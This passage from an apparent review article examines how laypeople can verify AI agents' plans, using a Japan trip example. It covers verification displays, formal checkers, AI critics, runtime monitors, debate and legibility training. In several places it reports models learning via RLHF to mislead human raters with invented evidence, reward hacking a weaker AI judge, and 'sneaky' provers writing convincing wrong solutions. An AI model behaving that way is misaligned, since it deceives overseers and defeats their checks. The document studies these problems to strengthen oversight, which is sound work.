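The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were slightly more accurate with the combined display only because they rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the ordinary record.

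The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. Nine participants checked things that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic. People often made checks like these and then missed an error elsewhere. Someone who confirms that the sum is right may feel they have checked the answer, even if one of the prices in it is wrong.

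The display may also help more than the experiment showed. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the displays. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

### Arranging facts by their consequence

Another approach is to state the combined effect of the agent's steps. In one example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, but no other invoice data. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the approval screen quotes the user's instruction and states that the file contains data from the raw rows. The user then decides whether sending the file would break the instruction.

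The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four screens, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.6 |
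| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The extra facts made them somewhat better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, and more willing to refuse both. The response criterion, c, which is lower when people refuse more readily, fell from about 0.75 with the short description to 0.2 with the consequence screen.

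The effect of the arrangement alone is less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen. When actions were unsafe because of a dependency across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a dependency.

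All the statements about consequences were correct, so nobody knows whether people would notice a wrong one. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe actions than most users would, and made too few decisions to develop much approval fatigue.

For the Japan plan, a similar display could put the request, "Home on 16 May, at most $3,000", beside the outcome, "Home on 17 May, $3,150". This would make the wrong date and the overspend hard to miss, provided the software added up the individual prices instead of copying the total in step 10. The display would not reveal the mistake about the rail pass, because the plan lists those trains at zero cost.

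### Showing the agent's choices

Agents also make choices that the user never asked about, and some displays show these choices. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. The researchers first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and found that 36 of the participants' 301 prompts corrected an assumption the AI had made.

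They then built two tools that let users see and edit such assumptions. One went through the analysis in steps, showing the assumptions and code for each. The other divided the whole task into assumptions, a plan and code. Compared with an ordinary chat, the 18 people who tried the tools felt more in control and found it easier to check and correct the work, but they were no more successful at the tasks and no faster. Finding a check easy is therefore poor evidence that it works. Letting people edit a plan can also make the plan worse, as He and colleagues found.

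In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed a side panel that lists an agent's choices while it is still working. Each "decision card" names a decision the agent made because the user's request left it open. For example, an agent building a website for shared meals might choose a formula for how many dishes a group needs. The panel also suggests other ideas to explore.

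Sixteen employees of a technology company used an agent to make videos or small web applications, once with the panel and once without it. With the panel, they spent 13 percent of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35 percent without it. Six noticed an unwanted decision before the agent had finished, when they could still stop it. However, the median rating for mental effort doubled, from 2.5 out of 7 without the panel to 5 with it.

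The researchers did not measure how many unwanted decisions people missed. The cards could also be too technical. One designer with no coding background saw cards about the choice of algorithm, but wanted to know about spacing and fonts. A layperson might similarly ignore an important card because they don't understand its wording.

### Showing the paths not taken

A decision is easier to judge when it is shown next to the alternatives. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that the pupils live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher confirms the price on the website and buys the tickets, but has to pay a surcharge on arrival. If the agent had shown the prices for both residents and non-residents, the teacher would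 have known that residency mattered.

The researchers tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each person considered two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, they estimated the answer, saw results from an AI's data analysis, and estimated again. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine for the other, each based on different but defensible choices.

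People who saw only a single analysis moved towards its result more than people who also saw alternatives. The weight of advice, which is 0 when people ignore a result and 1 when they adopt it completely, was 0.28 lower with the alternatives. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result, so the effect would probably be smaller with a typical one.

People also took about 138 seconds longer when they saw alternatives, and the task felt harder. Nine analyses seemed to help slightly more than three, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so a few alternatives may provide most of the benefit.

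When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or variable. The best reason to display alternatives is that people seldom think of them unprompted. But every analysis in the experiment was defensible, so it tested whether people put too much weight on one result, not whether they could find errors. Some participants also used the alternatives badly, including one who chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed.

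Showing more information doesn't always increase the reader's effort. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tree of the directions an agent pursued, postponed or ruled out during a long research task. The 14 researchers who tried it reported a lower workload than with an ordinary chat record. They had a long record to understand either way, and the tree helped them navigate it. In the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment, by contrast, the alternatives gave people more to read than a single analysis did. The *Atlas* participants were experts, however, and the main results are their own ratings.

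### Comparing the displays

The table compares the displays designed for agents and AI data analysis.

| Display | What it shows | Errors it could expose | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions | Odd or missing actions | 39% of wrong answers caught | 390 s per answer | No figure |
| Citations | Reasons linked to screenshots | Claims that the evidence contradicts | 52% of wrong answers caught | 390 s per answer | No figure |
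| Specification | Requirements and assumptions | Unmet requirements, unwanted assumptions | 65% of wrong answers caught | 525 s per answer | No figure |
| Combined display | The specification linked to the full record | The same, plus mistakes in the details | 54% of wrong answers caught, as with the record alone | 12 s faster than the record alone | Higher when people missed an error |
| Consequence screen | The combined effect of several steps | Forbidden combinations of allowed steps | 76% of unsafe actions refused, compared with 68% for the log | 5 s faster than the log | Matched accuracy slightly better |
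| Steps with editable assumptions | What the AI took for granted | Wrong assumptions | No difference in task success | No difference | No figure, but people felt more in control |
| Decision cards | Choices the agent makes as it works | Unwanted choices | Not measured | No clear change in waiting time | No figure |
| Path map | Alternatives the agent did not choose | Choices that affect the result | Less weight on extreme results, error detection not measured | 138 s slower than one analysis | Almost unchanged |

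The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the displays. Most participants worked in technology or had some training in data analysis, and most were reviewing work that the agent had begun or finished. None of these studies tested whether a display helps laypeople catch more errors in a plan before they approve it.

A specification, like the assumptions question, could draw a traveller's attention to the missing driving permit. A path map might do the same by showing a bus tour of the lakes as an alternative to the hire car and mentioning that the tour requires no permit. But in the experiments, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand, and expert analysts supplied the choices in the path maps. An AI-generated display, like an AI-written checklist, could omit the same things as the plan.

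## Can software or a second AI check the plan for a layperson?

Software can check some properties of a plan and involve the user only when a check fails. The most reliable programs of this kind check only whether the steps, in the given order, would lead from the starting facts to the goal. A second AI can look for a wider range of faults, but it can miss real ones and report ones that don't exist.

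### How a formal check works

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs*, give a standard definition of a plan. Let f be a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and gives the state that results. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ that leads from the initial state s₀ to the goal state s_g:

f(… f(f(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ) = s_g

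In practice, a state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it adds or removes. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI agents, the most widely used language for describing states and actions is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and a program called VAL can check plans written in it.

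A checker goes through the plan one step at a time. If a step's preconditions are all on the current list of facts, the checker updates the list with the step's effects and moves on. If a precondition is missing, the checker stops and reports which one. After the last step, it compares the list with the goal. Here is the check for two steps of the Japan plan.

| Step | Facts before the step | Preconditions | Result |
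|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Bus to Lake Kawaguchi | In Tokyo, has a US licence | In Tokyo | Passes, and "in Tokyo" becomes "at the lake" |
| 6. Hire a car | At the lake, has a US licence | At the lake, has a US licence, has an international driving permit | Fails, because there is no permit |

The assistant could repair the plan by adding a step for getting the permit, with the precondition "in the United States". If it put this step on 12 May, the check would fail again, because the traveller would already be in Tokyo.

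Checkers can also track amounts. If the traveller starts with $3,000 and the checker subtracts the cost of each step, $330 remains after step 9. Step 10 is $480 for meals, so the check fails there. But the traveller may prefer to cut something other than meals, so the first step to fail is not always the one to change.

Such checks take little computation. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for a simulated environment, checks each action with about 250 lines of hand-written rules and no language model, and the checking time grows in proportion to the plan's length.

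### What a pass proves

The checker found the missing permit only because somebody had listed it as a precondition for hiring a car. Without that entry, the same plan would have passed. Step 9 would also have passed if the rules stated that the rail pass covers every bullet train. Passing proves only that the plan fits the checker's model of Japan, which may be wrong.

The goal can be wrong too. If it includes flying home on 16 May, the late flight fails the check. But if a language model wrote the goal from the traveller's request and made the same mistake about the date, the flight would pass. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by generating the formal constraints first, then writing requests to match. Real requests come without formal constraints, so a person or a program has to translate the requests into them.

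Translation into PDDL has been a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which PDDL written by language models usually had valid syntax but the right meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of cases. Those figures probably come from older models. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule and Hauswirth (2026) compared methods on 711 planning problems. Earlier methods that translated the problem into PDDL reached at most 45.3 percent, while language models that planned directly reached up to 74.5 percent. Their own system, which repeatedly analyses and revises its translation, beat both. A layperson who cannot read PDDL would still struggle to notice a translation error.

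### Pairing a language model with a checker

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a language model suggests plans, and separate programs called critics test them. Hard critics check correctness, including preconditions, timing and budgets. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and may be language models. When a critic rejects a plan, its objections are sent to the language model, which generates another plan. The user receives a plan only if every hard critic accepts it, so if the system fails, the user should get no plan rather than a bad one.

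In tests, about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked when it planned alone. With feedback from VAL, the success rate rose to 82 percent on block-stacking problems, within 15 rounds of feedback, and to 70 percent on delivery problems. On a travel-planning benchmark, automated critics raised success to about six times the baseline, but the best earlier result with GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.7 percent, and six times that would still leave more than 95 percent of requests without a valid plan.

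Language models can now solve many planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. Plans still need checking, because even this model failed on 115 tasks. The researchers used a validation program to decide which plans worked, and ordinary users have no such program.

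Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately kept people out of the loop of proposing and testing plans. Experts instead help build the model once for each domain, and users help clarify each request. An experiment by He and colleagues with everyday tasks drew on the same proposal, but they suggested that people could replace the sound planner. Participants' trust in a plan had almost no relation to its quality, which supports giving the planner's job to software where possible.

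### A checked plan and an agent that departs from it

He, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested *Soteria*, a more recent system that checks a plan before the agent takes any action. For example, if an airline forbids cancelling a booking once the customer has flown any part of it, Soteria would reject a cancellation plan that checks when the customer booked but not whether they have already flown. A separate monitor then checks each action as the agent works and blocks any that would break a rule.

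The researchers added these parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks.

| Tasks completed or abandoned without breaking a rule | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with no formal check | 74% | 54% |
| Plan with a formal check | 80% | 56% |
| The same, with ready-made parts for common procedures | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with a monitor during the work | 100% | 100% |

Checking the plan alone helped only a little. With the ready-made parts, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed the check, so most of the remaining violations probably occurred because the agent departed from its plan. A user who approves a formally checked plan therefore still needs something to monitor the agent's actions.

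The 100 percent is true almost by definition, because the researchers' rules determine both what the monitor blocks and what counts as a violation. It also doesn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks. Across three task sets and four models, the full system completed between 9 and 90 percent of tasks.

Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks, and the researchers had to correct some and add others when they audited the results. That work makes sense for an airline, which can use the rules for thousands of customers, but a traveller planning one holiday would need a company or public body to supply them.

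### Letting laypeople set the rules

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) built *VeriPlan* to involve users in writing the rules. It uses GPT-4 to extract rules from a request and turn them into logical formulas. It shows the rules in plain English, and the user confirms or corrects them and decides how strictly each should apply. A model checker, a program that examines every state a plan can reach, then lists the rules the plan breaks.

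Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as scheduling a week or cooking several dishes at once. They rated it higher than a language model alone on output, usefulness and satisfaction. The researchers did not measure whether people caught more errors. When they removed the feature for reviewing rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they could not correct it.

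The English sentence a user confirms may not match the formula the checker uses. In one of VeriPlan's published examples, the rule that meatballs cannot be cooked until the ingredients are mixed becomes G(¬brown U mix), with names shortened. G means "at every moment" and U means "until", so the formula requires that, at every moment, there is no browning until mixing happens. Read literally, this forbids browning the meatballs after mixing has finished, because the ingredients would have to be mixed again first. Removing the G would fix the formula, but a cook who saw only the English sentence would have no reason to object.

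### Asking a planner questions

A layperson can also learn about a plan by asking how changing part of it would affect the outcome. In *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, Horn and Gnad connected a chat assistant to a planning program that can find which actions every solution needs and whether any solution remains if the user forbids a particular action. The language model only translates questions into commands and explains the results.

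Ten people who had never used the planning program solved all 12 block-stacking tasks with the assistant, compared with an average of 9.5 when they typed the commands themselves. They took about 16 minutes in total instead of 45. The commands were very hard to read, so typing them was an easy method to beat, and the researchers did not test a language model without the planner. The assistant also occasionally misreported the planner's results, in one case giving a different number.

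Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested explanations of why a plan cannot satisfy every wish in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. Their program finds sets of wishes that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if the user drops any one of them. In the Japan plan, correcting the flight date brings the cost to $3,030. If everything else stays fixed, the hire car ($90), the museums and gardens ($150) and the $3,000 limit form such a set. A traveller who asks why the plan has no hire car would learn that including it means giving up the museums and gardens or spending more than $3,000.

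The researchers recruited 40 laypeople for each of three planning problems, and half could ask such questions and get explanations. Those people tended to find better combinations of wishes, most clearly in a problem about a parent's busy afternoon. The benefit may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers excluded 11 people who could get explanations but asked no questions, and kept people in the other group who would have ignored the explanations.

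When the researchers asked what would have helped, the people without explanations most often asked for clarification of the problem's rules, such as whether a child could leave a guitar at the music lesson. These people wanted to know what the model assumed about the world, which a proof that the plan fits the model does not show. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, conversational version that uses language models to answer questions about conflicting goals.

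### AI critics and invented faults

Many plans depend on facts that nobody has put into formal rules. An AI critic, a language model that looks for faults in another model's work, can still comment on these plans. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes the best-known early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was trained partly on code in which people had planted errors. It caught more bugs than OpenAI's contracted code reviewers, and reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring errors.

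CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust it to find more real problems, but it then reported more false ones too. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Those people could read code, so the result doesn't show that a layperson could filter out a critic's mistakes.

Suppose a travel plan contains 25 claims, two of which are wrong. A cautious critic that flags half of the wrong claims and 2 percent of the right ones will raise, on average, one valid objection and 0.5 false ones. A more sensitive critic that flags 90 percent of the wrong claims and 20 percent of the right ones will raise 1.8 valid objections and 4.6 false ones, so the traveller has to check about six objections, most of them false. If the planner improves until only one claim in 100 is wrong, about 4 percent of the sensitive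 critic's objections will be valid.

The traveller now has to judge the critic as well as the plan. This can still be easier than checking the plan without a critic, because an objection such as "Pass holders pay extra on the Nozomi" gives the traveller a specific claim to check. But when the critic doesn't object to a claim, the traveller can't tell whether it checked the claim properly or missed an error.

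### When the planner and critic make the same mistakes

Like a second human reviewer, an AI critic helps less if it misses the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so choosing a critic from another company may help less than a user would expect.

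The *Soteria* experiments included a judge that ran on the same model as the agent and reviewed each action. With the judge, between 60 and 91 percent of tasks were free of violations, depending on the model and the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, the figure was 82 percent with or without the judge. For GPT-5.4-mini on a set of computer tasks, the judge raised it from 42 to 86 percent, but no task was then both completed and free of violations. These results do not show whether the judge failed because it shared the agent's errors or because of other weaknesses. They show that a second AI may make no difference, or may prevent violations mainly by stopping the work.

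Other AI reviewers have done better at narrower jobs, including the classifier that blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer can also be more independent of the planner if it works from different evidence. Even if both are the same model, a reviewer that reads the railway's current rules is more likely to catch the rail pass error than one that relies on memory.

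### AI critics can trust tools too much

A critic might also rely on the output of another program, such as a formal checker. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested what happens when that output is wrong. Language models were asked to decide whether pieces of code had a security flaw, and were given notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present, and others that one was missing. In both cases, the model could have found the truth by reading the code.

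| DeepSeek-chat's correct verdicts | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, falsely described as safe | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired code, falsely described as unsafe | 67% | 79% |

The model missed more flaws when given false assurances, but false alarms improved its accuracy, apparently because they led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. False assurances also reduced flaw detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. Some models were not misled, and the study covered only short pieces of code, so the effect may differ in size for plans.

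As in Skitka's experiments, people seem to make these errors mainly because they don't check. They would probably check the rail pass after a false report that it is invalid, but might not after a false report that it is valid.

Telling the models to be suspicious of assurances did not reliably help. A better method was to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the model which notes had failed. This raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Similarly, a travel assistant could separately check the claim "the pass covers this train" against the railway's website before a critic reviews the whole plan.

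### Which checks to hand over

The table applies these findings to the Japan plan. The way it divides the work is a judgement, and nobody has tested it with laypeople.

| Question | What can check it | What the traveller still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prices fit the budget? | Ordinary software | Enter the budget |
| Do the dates match the request? | Ordinary software | Enter the dates directly, so that an AI can't misread them |
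| Can the steps happen in this order? | A formal checker with rules written by experts | Find out which rules it covers |
| Is the rail pass rule right? | An AI that consults the railway's website | Read the rule if a mistake would be expensive |
| Is a permit or other step missing? | A formal checker or critic, if it knows about the requirement | Ask someone who has made a similar trip |
| Does the agent follow the plan? | A monitor that can block actions | Check the bookings while they can still be cancelled |
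| Is this the right trip? | No one else | Decide what matters most |

The easiest improvement is to have software check the sums and dates, because it does this almost perfectly and people often skip it. The missing permit is harder to catch, but if a car-hire company listed its requirements in a form software could read, any traveller's checker could identify the precondition that the AI left out.

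Even if every check works, the user still has to make some decisions. Software can show that the hire car, the museums and the $3,000 limit do not fit together, but the traveller has to choose which to give up.

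## Can laypeople supervise AI systems that know more than they do?

Software can take over some of the checking, but developers also use people's judgements to train the systems that write the plans. Scalable oversight therefore depends on keeping those judgements reliable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters can't see a certain kind of error, this training won't remove it and may encourage it. Suppose raters compare two versions of the Japan plan, and only one includes a step for getting a driving permit. Raters who have never heard of the permit may prefer the shorter plan, and the model would then learn to leave the step out.

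Developers can avoid this problem in mathematics and much of programming, because a computer can check the answers. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that many other tasks have subjective or vague descriptions, so people still have to judge the results.

### Training that rewards convincing errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run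 it.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase.

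Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. One faulty program passed all of the student's tests but only 27 percent of the full set.

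These models were tiny by current standards, and the programming reward used two simple tests in place of human ratings, because students usually wrote only two or three tests. However, models trained on whether their outputs were actually correct misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make errors more convincing, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current models.

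A similar problem occurs when an AI does the judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and let a weaker Gemini model decide the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, a failure known as reward hacking. The researchers could see this because they knew the correct answers, which developers who train a model to plan holidays usually don't.

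### Sandwiching: non-experts, a model and experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to study oversight before AI systems surpass everyone. In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then score the result. A method that succeeds in these experiments might also work on tasks that nobody can check.

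Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some answered specialised exam questions, and others had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes at least 15 minutes to read. The researchers scored the answers with existing answer keys instead of having experts score them.

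| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from other publications | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Some participants asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, which exposed inconsistencies. A traveller could similarly ask about the rail pass in a new conversation, where the existing plan can't affect the reply.

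When the weighted vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to question them.

The experiment was also small, with five participants per task. The researchers excluded the best one because that person outperformed the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when someone supervises an AI on a problem with no known answer.

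### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model tries to persuade people of something false.

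The judges answered questions about stories they had not read. The debaters had the stories and could show the judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. When skilled humans debated, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced them, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, so debate gave no advantage.

GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, and judges often noticed. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the human consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to reveal.

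*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), reports that human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates between AIs, 78 percent after consultancies, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and 60 percent when they saw only the question. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did.

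The human judges in these two experiments were not typical laypeople. Most of Michael and colleagues' participants were competitive debaters, and Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of the 30 people they trained. The quotations probably helped a lot too. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges instead of people and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had all the information the debaters had, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

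### An experiment with 507 non-experts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden stories or verified quotations. They recruited about 690 people online and kept the responses of 507. The questions covered unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules.

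Each person chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, restricting an existing market. The false one was that the government dropped exploratory research because supersonic travel was not viable.

Most participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, defended the two statements over three rounds. Others questioned a single copy that defended one statement. Everyone then chose again, and some discussed the question before making a final choice. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

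| What happened between the choices | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56 | 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63 | 76 |
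| Debate, then majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 | 68 |

Only the gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Discussion after the debate increased people's confidence but not their accuracy.

The researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted if it had held a vote.

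The consultancy result was the most worrying, because people became much more confident without becoming more accurate. Of the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 16 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 18 switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Of the 92 in the debate group, 19 switched to the right answer and only four switched to a wrong one.

### How far does 58 percent go?

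The 57.6 percent is slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 92 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67 percent, which includes 50 percent.

Part of the 16-point gain may be due to the debate group's unusually poor start. Two other groups also read a debate on the same question before their discussions. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose ten points, from 48.5 percent to 58.6 percent, and the final figure is clearly above chance. No group answered twice without an intervention in between, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering on their own.

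Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The debate group's final accuracy was nine percentage points higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. The changes in participants' answers are stronger evidence for debate, because people who read a debate rarely gave up a correct answer.

Suppose a layperson judges both sound and flawed plans correctly 58 percent of the time (a d′ of about 0.4). If 100 of 1,000 plans are flawed, the person rejects 58 of them along with 378 sound ones. Of the 564 approved plans, 42 are flawed. The review lowers the share of flawed plans from 10 percent to 7.4 percent, and few users would give up 378 sound plans for that improvement.

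If plans were approved with the weighted vote's accuracy, 5.6 percent of the approved plans would be flawed. Much of the gain from voting follows from arithmetic. If three people are each right 58.6 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 63 percent of the time, close to the 62.5 percent that Carro and colleagues calculated.

Weak judgements could still be useful for training if developers combine many of them. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 58 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 95 percent of the time. But this works only if their errors are mostly random. In the debate group, people who began with a false belief about the general subject improved from 20 to 44 percent accuracy, which is still worse than guessing. A majority of 101 such people would be right only 11 percent of the time. Laypeople who share a misconception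 would therefore train a model to repeat it, even if developers hired many of them.

Relying on laypeople only when they are confident would partly solve the problem. In a combined sample of people who had read debates, those who were at least 85 percent confident were right three-quarters of the time. But they made up only 28 percent of the sample, so experts would have to decide most cases.

### What debate does for weaker AI judges

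Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72 to 48 percent. The researchers suggest that AI judges gained less than people because the models had already learned many of the facts. Results from AI judges may therefore not hold for laypeople.

Experiments with AI judges can still show what makes a debate useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI tried to solve a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic model then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Unlike most debaters in earlier experiments, the solver and critic did not have to defend positions assigned by the researchers.

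The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three cases, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. Further rounds of argument after a single critique brought almost no further improvement.

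If the same holds for people, an assistant could show a plan with one independent critique instead of a long debate. The traveller would still have to look up whether the critic's objections are correct.

Debate can also help during training. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded a critic for persuading the AI judge that a solution was wrong, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when known answers determined the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

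In early trials without a word limit, critics also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. They won almost every time, even against correct solutions. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated fault. Human judges might also favor long critiques, particularly when tired.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach, called legibility training, is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model in two roles. The "helpful" version had to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" version had to write incorrect solutions that it accepted.

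As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful version's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky version's. A developer would release only the helpful version, so the method could make honest work easier to check. But a clear solution can still be wrong, and the same training produced wrong solutions that misled people more.

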